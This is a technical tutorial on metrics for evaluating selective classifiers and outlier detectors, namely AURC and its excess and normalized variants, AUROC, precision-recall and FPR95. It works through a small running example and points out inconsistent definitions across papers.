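# Evaluation metrics for selective classifiers: AURC, AUROC and AuSRT, and where they disagree

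## What a selective classifier does and what its evaluation needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned character, or "normal" or "abnormal" for an image of a cell. A selective classifier can also withhold the label. It consists of a classifier and a selector, which accepts or rejects each input. The classifier labels the accepted inputs, and the rejected ones usually go to a person.

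A selective classifier should reject two kinds of input. Some are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data, but are hard to label, and the classifier will probably get them wrong. Others are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or outliers, which come from a different distribution, and none of the classifier's labels is right for them. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a photograph of a car given to a network trained to tell pets apart.

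Researchers usually summarise a selector's performance as the area under a curve. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) measures how well the selector accepts the classifier's errors last. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well it separates outliers from in-distribution inputs. AuSRT, a more recent metric, combines the two. All three are computed from a few counts.

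### The reject option

The reject option comes from work on machines that read business documents such as cheques. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out its theory in 1957 and extended it in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Poor printing and noise in the reading device could make one character look like another, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned a loss to every outcome and asked which rule has the lowest average loss.

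The answer takes one line. Let m(x) be the probability of the most likely class, given the input x. The machine accepts x if m(x) is at least 1 − t and rejects it otherwise, where

t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If the loss is 10 for an error, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, the rejection threshold t is 0.1, and the classifier accepts only inputs whose most probable class has a probability of at least 0.9. Chow proved that no other rule has a lower error rate at the same rejection rate.

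The 1970 paper also shows that, near a given t, each further rejection removes t errors on average. At t = 0.1, rejecting another 100 inputs prevents about 10 errors and discards about 90 correct answers. The first rejections discard the fewest correct answers per error prevented, while removing the last few errors takes many rejections. Because this tradeoff changes with t, Chow took the whole curve of error rate against rejection rate as the complete description of a recognition system.

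The vocabulary used today comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who introduced the term "selective classification" in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They defined a selective classifier as a pair (f, g) of classifier and selection function, and described it by its coverage (how much it accepts) and its risk (the average loss on what it accepts). Neither number means much alone, since a selector that rejects everything never errs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that, for linear classifiers, there are distributions on which a selector must reject every input to guarantee zero errors.

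Chow's rule requires the true class probabilities, which are rarely available. In practice developers choose a score s(x), which assigns a number to each input, and a threshold τ, and accept x when s(x) ≥ τ. One classifier with one score therefore gives a family of selective classifiers, one for each place the threshold can fall in the ranking of inputs by score. If ten test inputs have ten different scores, moving the threshold gives eleven selectors, from one that accepts nothing to one that accepts everything.

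Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, stress that rescaling a score without reordering the inputs does not change the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. A score can therefore be useless as a probability estimate and still be a good basis for rejecting inputs.

The most common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A neural network classifier typically ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and the MSP is the largest of these. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for detecting both errors and outliers. They also showed that its value can be misleading. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, and misclassified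 digits an average of 86%. Even so, a correctly classified digit had a higher MSP than a misclassified one in 97% of pairs.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, note that when every error costs the same, 1 − MSP is the network's own estimate of the chance that its prediction is wrong. Thresholding MSP therefore applies Chow's 1957 rule with estimated probabilities in place of true ones. This justification covers only ID inputs, because Chow's theory assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes.

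### Three groups of inputs and a running example

When a test set includes outliers, its inputs fall into three groups: ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly (c), ID inputs that it labels wrongly (w), and outliers (o). The classifier determines which ID inputs are c and which are w, and the score ranks all the inputs for acceptance.

Xia and Bouganis used this division to show that outlier detection and selective classification have different goals. An outlier detector should separate o from c and w, but a system meant to make good predictions should separate c from w and o, since rejecting a w only discards a wrong prediction. They call this second task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, or SCOD.

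The three areas reward different orders accordingly.

| Metric | Best order, most acceptable first | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | c before w | where the outliers stand |
| AUROC | c and w before o | whether an ID input is c or w |
| AuSRT | c, then w, then o | the order within each group |

AuSRT is slightly stricter than the task as Xia and Bouganis frame it. Its horizontal axis counts every accepted ID input, whether classified correctly or not, so AuSRT still improves when a misclassified ID input (w) is ranked above an OOD input (o).

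In the small example used throughout, a classifier receives ten test inputs, five ID and five outliers, and labels three of the ID inputs correctly. Two scores, A and B, rank the inputs as follows, with the most acceptable input in position 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | c | c | o | c | o | w | o | w | o | o |
| Score B | c | w | c | c | w | o | o | o | o | o |

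A ranks the classifier's errors better, and B ranks the outliers better.

### Coverage, selective risk, TPR and FPR

Suppose the threshold on score A accepts the first six inputs, c c o c o w. These are three correctly classified ID inputs, one misclassified ID input and two outliers. Four quantities describe this working point, meaning the fixed threshold and its consequences.

- **Coverage** is the fraction of inputs that the selector accepts. Over ID inputs alone it is (accepted ID inputs) / (all ID inputs) = 4/5 = 0.8.
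- **Selective risk** is the average loss on the accepted ID inputs: (sum of their losses) / (accepted ID inputs). With 0/1 loss, where an error counts 1 and a correct answer 0, it is the error rate among them, here 1/4 = 0.25.
- **True positive rate (TPR)** is the probability that the selector accepts an ID input. On a test set it is (accepted ID inputs) / (all ID inputs) = 4/5 = 0.8, the same number as coverage over ID inputs. The accepted w counts as a true positive, although its label is wrong.
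- **False positive rate (FPR)** is the probability that the selector accepts an outlier: (accepted outliers) / (all outliers) = 2/5 = 0.4.

In symbols, writing [s(x) ≥ τ] for 1 if the selector accepts x and 0 if it does not, f for the classifier, y for the true label and ℓ for the loss:

TPR(τ) = Σ [s(x) ≥ τ] / n, summed over the n ID inputs

FPR(τ) = Σ [s(x) ≥ τ] / m, summed over the m outliers

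selective risk(τ) = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) · [s(x) ≥ τ] / Σ [s(x) ≥ τ], both sums over the ID inputs

The classifier's accuracy limits how low the selective risk can go at a given coverage, however well the score orders the predictions. Rabanser and Papernot describe the ideal selector as one that accepts all correct predictions before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy on all ID inputs is a, the ideal selector makes no errors up to coverage a, and its risk at any higher coverage k is 1 − a/k. The classifier in the example has a = 0.6, so its lowest possible risk at coverage 0.8 is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, which score A achieves.

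Readers who compare papers should check the definitions first, because the same words cover different counts:

- Coverage may include outliers. Franc and colleagues call this total coverage; in the example it is 6/10 = 0.6. They prefer TPR because total coverage depends on the share of outliers among the inputs, which is usually unknown and can change over time.
- Selective risk may count each accepted outlier as an error, as it does in Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. The working point above then has a risk of 3/6 = 0.5.
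- Chow's error rate divides by all inputs, including the rejected ones. Over the five ID inputs it is 1/5 = 0.2, where selective risk is 0.25.
- *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) takes outliers as the positive class, so that its false positives are ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. That rate is 1 − TPR in the terms above, or 0.2.
- The symbol α is the relative cost of accepting outliers for Franc and colleagues, and the share of ID data for Xia and Bouganis.

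Throughout what follows, coverage and selective risk refer to ID inputs, and FPR to accepted outliers.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy measures the classifier at full coverage, where the selector rejects nothing. The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 0.6 with either score, so accuracy cannot distinguish A from B.

Accuracy alone can hide large differences between selective classifiers. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small neural networks to sort 917 cervical cell images into normal and abnormal. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the better network and an average of both. They then ranked the predictions by MSP, which is still the standard choice. The single network made no errors in its most confident 18.3% of predictions (about 168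 images), while the average made none in its most confident 72.8% (about 668 images). This difference would matter to a laboratory that wanted to send only doubtful cells to a specialist.

The size of that gap needs some caution because the error-free share depends on a single image in each ranking, the highest-placed error. The average of the two networks also had the lower AURC in all five test splits, which is broader evidence that its ranking is better. With no rejections, however, it passed 14 abnormal cells as normal, while the single network passed 10.

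Accuracy also fails as a measure of the selector itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that if one class is much more common than the other, a detector can reach a high accuracy by always guessing the common one. With 990 ID inputs and 10 outliers, a selector that accepts everything is right about the origin of 99% of the inputs but catches no outliers. Its TPR and FPR both equal 1, which shows that it doesn't separate ID inputs from outliers.

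The risk and coverage at a single working point give more information than accuracy, and may be enough for a system already in use. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish this case from the development of new methods. A clinic that has fixed its threshold wants to know the risk at that threshold, for example the error rate at 70% coverage. Someone designing a new score does not know which threshold its users will choose, and needs a metric that covers all of them. Some papers report both kinds of result. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, gives AURC and the risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9.

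Even a metric that covers all thresholds depends on which groups the score should separate, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues trained two versions of the same network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training, and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The ordinary network had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, but the CutMix network had the better AUROC when images of handwritten digits served as outliers. Part of the reversal may come from the scores, since the team used MSP for the first comparison and a different score for the second. The running example avoids this complication because A and B use the same classifier and inputs and differ only in how they order those inputs.

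## Computing the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC)

AURC is computed only on ID inputs, so the first step is to remove outliers from the test set. In the running example, this leaves five ID inputs, ordered c c c w w by score A and c w c c w by score B.

### The calculation

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, introduced AURC as a measure of how good a confidence score is. The calculation has four steps:

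1. Run the classifier on the n ID test inputs and record the loss of each prediction, 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong.
2. Sort the inputs by score, with the most acceptable first.
3. For every k from 1 to n, divide the number of errors among the first k inputs by k. This is the selective risk at coverage k/n.
4. Average the n risks.

In symbols, with ℓᵢ for the loss of the input in position i:

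R_k = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_k) / k

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

| Accepted inputs (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average (AURC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Risk with score A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.130 |
| Risk with score B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.297 |

The average starts at k = 1 because a selector that accepts nothing has a risk of 0/0. Both rows end at 2/5, the classifier's error rate, because the order doesn't matter at full coverage. They also agree at k = 4, where each selector has accepted three correct predictions and one error. The difference in AURC between A and B comes entirely from k = 2 and k = 3, where B has already accepted an error and A has not.

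AURC is therefore the error rate a user can expect among accepted predictions if every coverage is equally likely. On a realistic test set, the curve is much smoother than in the example. Geifman and colleagues plotted it for a network tested on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. The risk was about 0.29 when the network classified every image and about 0.06 when it classified only the half it was most confident about.

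The running error rate depends on the order of the inputs, so without a rule for tied scores, AURC depends on the order in which the test file lists them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classification, uses the risk expected if the tied inputs were in random order. Suppose score B gave its first two inputs, c and w, the same value. Putting c first gives an AURC of 0.297, putting w first gives 0.497, and using the expected risk gives 0.397.

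Computing the AURC is rarely slow. Sorting the n inputs by confidence once and keeping a running sum of their losses takes about n ln n steps, while recounting the accepted inputs at every threshold takes on the order of n².

### What a single error costs

The formula can also be read one error at a time. An error in position j enters every running error rate from k = j to k = n, and it adds 1/k to each. Its total weight is

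1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

and AURC is the average over all inputs of weight times loss. With five inputs the weights, from the first position to the last, are 2.283, 1.283, 0.783, 0.450 and 0.200. Score A has its errors in positions 4 and 5, which gives (0.450 + 0.200)/5 = 0.130. Score B has them in positions 2 and 5, which gives (1.283 + 0.200)/5 = 0.297.

In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the same weight for the population, the distribution from which the test set is sampled. Let G(x) be the rank percentile of input x by confidence, the fraction of ID inputs that score no higher than x. The most confident inputs have G close to 1.

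The derivation follows one input through all coverages. A selector with coverage c accepts the top fraction c of inputs, so it accepts x whenever c is at least 1 − G(x). At each such coverage the loss on x counts with a factor of 1/c, because selective risk divides by the accepted fraction. Adding up these factors over all coverages from 1 − G(x) to 1 gives

∫ dc/c = −ln(1 − G(x))

and therefore

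AURC = E[ −ln(1 − G(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where E is the average over the ID distribution.

| Rank percentile G | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an error | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

An error at the 99th percentile of confidence adds as much to AURC as about 44 errors at the 10th. An error's weight grows without limit as its percentile approaches 100. Traub and colleagues propose a different area, AUGRC, largely because of this emphasis on confident errors.

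The weights average 1. Selective risk at any fixed coverage is an ordinary average over the accepted inputs, so its weights add up to 1, and averaging over coverages does not change that total. The integral of −ln(1 − z) from 0 to 1 is therefore 1, and the five weights in the example add up to 5. Zhou and colleagues thus describe AURC as a redistribution of the classifier's risk, since it gives some inputs more weight and others less while the total stays the same. The weights for a finite test set also average 1, although AURC computed from a test set is generally a slightly biased estimate of the population value.

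If a score carries no information about which predictions are wrong, the errors receive an average weight of one, and AURC equals the classifier's error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, uses this case as its baseline. Rejecting predictions in arbitrary order leaves the risk at the overall error rate at every coverage.

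The loss in the weighted form does not have to be 0 or 1. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UtilityBench* that counting errors is not enough, because a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem does less harm than a wrong drug dose. They built a set of 15,000 questions and estimated the harm of an error on each by having language models compare four questions at a time. With the usual 0/1 loss, two systems that make errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, however harmful those errors are. Using the estimated harm as the loss would separate them. Lei and colleagues instead define a new area, in which the weight falls linearly with rank.

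### Accuracy and ranking in one number

AURC depends on how many errors the classifier makes as well as on where the score puts them. Since the weights average one, it splits exactly into two terms:

AURC = error rate + covariance between weight and loss

The covariance is negative when errors tend to have low weights, as they should. In the example, both scores have an error rate of 0.4. Score A's ranking gives an AURC of 0.130, which is 0.270 below the error rate, and score B's gives 0.297, which is 0.103 below it.

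When two scores share a classifier, the first term is the same for both, so their AURCs can differ only because of the ranking. Comparisons between classifiers are harder to interpret. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 ImageNet classifiers with MSP as the score. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its accuracy did not exceed 95% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half. The two risk-coverage curves cross, and where they cross can't be determined from their AURCs.

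In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) traced the first network's problem to its score. They left the network unchanged and replaced MSP with a score computed from its raw outputs, before the softmax. This score is the largest output after subtracting the outputs' mean and dividing by a measure of their overall size. No threshold on MSP brought the error rate below 5%, but with the new score the network reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage.

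They then applied the same method to 84 ImageNet classifiers, keeping MSP wherever the change brought no clear gain. Ordering the classifiers by AURC then gave almost the same list as ordering them by accuracy. So once every classifier has a reasonable confidence score, comparing their AURCs mostly compares their accuracies, at least on ImageNet. Testing whether a new training method improves how well confidence scores rank predictions requires a measure that removes the effect of accuracy.

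### The best possible AURC

Removing accuracy requires knowing how low AURC could go for a given classifier. A perfect score produces the ideal selector described earlier, which accepts every correct prediction before any error. If the classifier's error rate is r, that selector's risk is 0 up to coverage 1 − r and 1 − (1 − r)/c at any higher coverage c. The area under this curve is the integral from 1 − r to 1:

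best AURC = ∫ [1 − (1 − r)/c] dc = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

For small r this is close to r²/2.

| Error rate r | Best AURC | AURC of an uninformative score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| 0.40 | 0.094 | 0.40 | 0.306 |
| 0.80 | 0.478 | 0.80 | 0.322 |

Cattelan and Silva point out that the same AURC can therefore come from an uninformative score or an ideal one. An uninformative score has an AURC of 0.05 if the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, but 0.05 is the best possible value if the classifier is wrong about 30% of the time.

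Galil and colleagues show what AURC rewards when one classifier is more accurate and another ranks its predictions better. They imagine two classifiers that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who ignored every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 would never lose money with the second classifier.

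The first classifier nevertheless has the lower AURC, 0.05 against about 0.23 by the formula above. The second has the lower risk only up to a coverage of 0.42. Past that point its risk climbs to 60% as it accepts its errors. The first classifier is the reasonable choice when averaging over all coverages, but an investor who needs only a few safe predictions should choose the second.

The formula with the logarithm is an approximation for a finite test set. The exact value comes from writing the perfect order down and applying the four steps to it:

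best AURC = (1/n) · Σ i / (n(1 − r) + i), summed over i from 1 to the number of errors

For the network on CIFAR-100, Geifman and colleagues obtained 0.04802 from the sum and 0.04800 from the logarithm, so the choice makes no practical difference with 10,000 images, but it matters with five inputs. Score A orders the five inputs perfectly, so its AURC, 0.130, is the best possible. The sum gives this value, while the logarithm gives 0.094. The sum is larger by roughly r/(2n), a difference worth checking for test sets of a few hundred inputs or fewer.

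Both formulas assume 0/1 loss. With any other loss, the perfect order puts the smallest losses first, and the best AURC depends on all the individual losses as well as their average.

### Excess and normalized AURC

Geifman and colleagues subtracted the best AURC from the actual one and called the result excess AURC, or E-AURC:

excess AURC = AURC − best AURC

A perfect score has an excess of zero. In the example, score A has an excess of 0 and score B an excess of 0.297 − 0.130 = 0.167. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) applies the measure to language models, with the share of questions answered as coverage and the rate of hallucinated answers as risk. The perfect order then withholds every hallucination before any correct answer.

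The subtraction removes only part of the influence of accuracy. Galil and colleagues showed this with two classifiers, one wrong 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each gives every prediction the same confidence, so its confidence scores can't separate errors from correct answers. A measure of ranking should score the two equally, but their excess AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178, which favors the more accurate classifier.

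The last column of the table above shows why. An uninformative score has an AURC of r, so its excess is r minus the best AURC, or −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which still depends on r. It peaks at 0.368 when the classifier is wrong 63% of the time, and shrinks towards zero as the classifier approaches perfect accuracy. A low excess may therefore mean only that the classifier made few errors. At an error rate of 5%, even an uninformative score has an excess of only 0.049, well below the 0.167 of score B, which carries some information.

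Galil and colleagues turned to the failure AUROC instead, the probability that a correctly classified input is ranked ahead of a misclassified one. Both of their uninformative classifiers score 0.5 on it. Cattelan and Silva object that a better failure AUROC does not always go with a better AURC. A developer who tunes a score for the first may therefore end up with a worse selective classifier by the second. They kept AURC and divided the excess by the excess of a random order, whose AURC is the error rate r:

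normalized AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (r − best AURC)

The result, NAURC, is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Score A gets 0. Score B gets 0.167/0.270 = 0.617, so it achieves about 38% of the improvement that a perfect score would bring over a random order. A score that is worse than random has an NAURC above 1. For example, an order that put both errors first would have an AURC of 0.713 and an NAURC of 2.16.

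EfficientNet-V2-XL had an NAURC of 0.44 with MSP, which the replacement score lowered to 0.17. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, had 0.18 with plain MSP, and none of the alternatives Cattelan and Silva tried improved it noticeably. They treated gains below 0.01 as negligible when averaging over classifiers, and noted that gains below 0.003 are too small to see on the plotted curve.

Cattelan and Silva found that, among the 84 classifiers with their best confidence scores, the more accurate ones still tended to have a lower NAURC. They take this to mean that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. That may be right, but the formula fixes NAURC's value only for perfect and random ordering, so imperfect confidence scores of the same quality may get different values at different accuracies. Traub and colleagues add that NAURC, as a rescaled AURC, keeps the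 heavy weight on confident errors.

All three versions rank confidence scores the same way when the classifier and test set are fixed. The error rate and the best AURC are then constants, and subtracting one constant and dividing by another does not change the order. The versions can disagree only when the classifiers differ.

### Different formulas under the same name

Published AURC values are not always comparable, because authors compute the area in different ways. The table applies four versions to the example.

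| Version | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the risks at k = 1 to n | 0.130 | 0.297 |
| Trapezoids from coverage 1/n to 1 | 0.090 | 0.257 |
| The same, divided by the width 1 − 1/n | 0.113 | 0.321 |
| Average of the risks up to coverage 0.6 only | 0 | 0.278 |

Albzour and Lam used the third version for their cell images. It joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines and then corrects for the missing stretch of coverage between 0 and 1/n. They also warn that merging the predictions from all five test splits into one curve can give a quite different area from averaging the five separate ones. They adjusted the confidence values separately for each split, so 0.9 in one split need not mean the same as 0.9 in another.

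Stopping the curve early is sensible when the user knows which coverages matter, and Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the risk over just those. It causes trouble when a paper doesn't report it. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a finding from an earlier study of language models, which compared a yes/no flag on a model's chain of reasoning with several alternatives that need little compute. Because the original study had not documented its AURC code, the reproduction computed the area twice, once over all coverages and once up to 73.7%, the share of answers that the flag accepts.

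The original claim that the flag beats all the low-compute alternatives failed across the full set of models and tasks with both the shortened area and the full one. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, however, the claim held with the shortened area and failed with the full one.

The best possible AURC depends only on the error rate and the size of the test set, so it can help identify an undocumented formula. The original study reported 0.068 for a perfect ranking of 300 problems at 63.0% accuracy. The formula for the full curve gives 0.079, and the reproduction estimates about 0.01 for the shortened curve, so neither fits. The reported value matches 0.37²/2, the best area when errors are divided by all inputs instead of the accepted ones. The original code may have computed that area, although a single matching number is weak evidence.

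*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty, defines excess AURC differently, as AURC − err · (1 − err), where err is the classifier's error rate. For score A this gives 0.13 − 0.24 = −0.11, but a true excess can't be negative, because no score has a lower AURC than the perfect one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper reports an accuracy of 87.7% and an AURC of 0.0229, for which the formula gives −0.085.

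The term err · (1 − err) roughly approximates the difference between the AURC of a random order and that of a perfect order (0.108 against 0.115 here). The formula therefore subtracts this difference when it should subtract the AURC of the perfect order. With the standard definition, the same result has a best AURC of 0.008, an excess AURC of 0.015 and an NAURC of 0.13. Readers can make this correction only because the paper reports accuracy alongside the plain AURC. If a paper reports only excess AURC, readers cannot check it.

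## Computing the AUROC for telling outliers from in-distribution inputs

The AURC calculation removed the outliers from the test set. To compute AUROC, we put them back and use only each input's score and whether the input is ID or an outlier, not its class label. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call it the standard metric for outlier detection, and it is the primary metric of *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images.

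### The ROC curve and the pair count

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, with ID inputs as the positive class. It starts at the lower left corner, where the selector accepts nothing. As the selector accepts inputs from the top of the ranking down, each ID input moves the curve up by 1/n and each outlier moves it right by 1/m, where n and m are the numbers of ID inputs and outliers.

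Score A's ranking is c c o c o w o w o o, so its curve goes up, up, right, up, right, up, right, up, right, right, in steps of 0.2. Every step to the right adds a column 0.2 wide, as tall as the TPR reached so far:

AUROC of A = 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) = 0.76

Score B ranks all five ID inputs first. Its curve goes straight up to the upper left corner and then right, so the area under it is 1.

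The height of each column is the fraction of ID inputs that rank ahead of one outlier, so adding up the columns amounts to counting pairs. Take every pair of one ID input and one outlier, and count it as won if the ID input ranks higher:

AUROC = (won pairs + half the tied pairs) / (n · m)

Score A wins 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 pairs against its five outliers, for a total of 19 out of 25. Score B wins all 25. The number of won pairs is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one sample tends to have larger values than another.

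To count the correctly ordered pairs without comparing each one, we can rank the inputs from 1 for the least acceptable to n + m for the most acceptable, add up the ranks of the ID inputs, and subtract n(n + 1)/2. Under score A, the ID inputs have ranks 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3, which add up to 34, so 34 − 15 = 19 pairs are ordered correctly. This shortcut matters for real benchmarks, which can have billions of pairs. One outlier set that Franc and colleagues use has 49,000 images and their ImageNet test set has 45,000, which makes 2.2 billion pairs, though the standard error depends on the numbers of images, not of pairs.

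Ties are worth checking for when the score is a softmax probability, because a confident network can output exactly 1 for many inputs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives the usual formula, which counts each tie as one half, and a stricter one that counts it as zero. Suppose a network has a confidence of 1 on every outlier and on 90% of ID inputs. The usual formula gives 0.45, not far from a random score's 0.5, while the stricter formula gives 0. A large difference between the two values means that many ID inputs and outliers share a score, so no threshold can separate them.

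### The area above the curve

The area above the ROC curve, 1 − AUROC, is the fraction of lost pairs. It is also an average of false positive rates. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues prove this identity in general in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), and AuSRT builds on this average.

To reach a TPR of k/n, the selector must accept the first k ID inputs in the ranking and every outlier ahead of the k-th. The FPR at that TPR is the fraction of outliers ahead of the k-th ID input, and each of those outliers forms one lost pair with that input. The average FPR over the n levels of TPR is therefore the number of lost pairs divided by n · m.

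| TPR | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Average (1 − AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR with score A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| FPR with score B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a user of score A is equally likely to want any of the five TPR levels, they will accept 24% of the outliers on average. AURC has a similar interpretation.

### Correct and incorrect predictions count the same

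If score A ranked the two misclassified inputs first among the ID inputs (w w o c o c o c o o), its AURC would rise from 0.130 to 0.713, but its AUROC would stay at 0.76.

Paplhám and colleagues make the same point by considering the best possible score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score has a higher TPR at any FPR than the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability density under the ID distribution divided by its density under the outlier distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the classifier or its loss, so replacing the classifier with a far worse one would not change which score is best for AUROC.

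The same pair count works on other groups. Applied to correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs, it gives the failure AUROC.

### The share of outliers

TPR is computed only over ID inputs and FPR only over outliers, so neither changes when outliers become more common, as long as the kind of outlier stays the same. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew 10,000 scores per simulation, with 1, 10 or 50% from the positive class, and ran 1,000 simulations for each share. The median area under the ROC curve was the same for all three shares, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

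With ID inputs as the positive class, the precision-recall curve plots precision, the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID, against recall, which is another name for TPR. The area under the curve is commonly computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each ID input in the ranking. For score A these are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/8, with a mean of 0.81. If we replace each outlier with ten copies that have the same score, the precisions become 1, 1, 3/13, 4/24 and 5/35, and the mean falls to 0.51, while AUROC stays at 0.76.

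An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 at any mix of outliers and in-distribution inputs, but its precision-recall area equals the share of positives, which here falls from 0.5 to 0.09. On the raw data of *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of outlier detection for reinforcement learning, an uninformative detector would have a precision-recall area of about 0.67, which might look like modest skill. The benchmark compares matched samples to bring this baseline close to 0.5.

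Many papers nevertheless recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when one group is rare, because they consider AUROC too optimistic in that case. *What Information Matters?*, a 2026 paper on outlier detection in graphs, repeats this advice. Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to a passing remark in a widely cited paper by Davis and Goadrich. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that authors often make the claim without a citation or cite papers that do not argue for it.

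McDermott and colleagues also explain how the two areas differ. Both average the FPR over the positive inputs, but the precision-recall area first divides each FPR by the fraction of all inputs accepted at that threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking weigh more. In score A's ranking, swapping the outlier in position 3 with the ID input just below it raises AUROC by 0.04, and so does the same swap at positions 7 and 8. Average precision rises by 0.050 for the first swap and by 0.018 for the second. The choice between the areas should depend on whether high-ranking mistakes are worse for the user, not on how rare one class is.

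The share of outliers matters once a system is running. Suppose a selector rejects every outlier and 5% of the ID inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, a person who checks the rejected inputs will see about 50 ID inputs for each outlier. AUROC does not measure this workload, but anyone who knows the TPR, the FPR and the share of outliers can calculate it. Areas under the precision-recall curve are not comparable between test sets with different shares of outliers, and Richardson and colleagues found that subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it does not fix this.

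### FPR at 95% TPR

Many papers report the FPR at 95% TPR (FPR95) next to AUROC. It is the fraction of outliers that the selector accepts when its threshold is low enough to accept 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, that means accepting all five, so FPR95 is 0.6 for score A and 0 for score B. In the table above, FPR95 is one entry in the row whose average is 1 − AUROC. It suits a user who will run the system near 95% TPR, but it depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores.

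FPR95 can refer to two different quantities. The definition above matches the one in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *What Information Matters?* counts outliers as positives, so its FPR95 is the fraction of ID inputs rejected when the selector catches 95% of outliers. Swapping which class is positive doesn't change AUROC, which compares the same pairs either way, but it can change FPR95 substantially.

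Suppose 90 of 100 ID inputs score above all 100 outliers, and the other 10 score below them. AUROC is 0.90 whichever class is positive, but FPR95 changes. If ID inputs are positive, accepting 95 of them means accepting every outlier, so FPR95 is 100%. If outliers are positive, rejecting 95 of them also rejects the 10 lowest-scoring ID inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. Stating which class is positive does not always make clear which FPR95 is reported. *OpenMIBOOD* treats outliers as positive but sets its FPR95 threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly.

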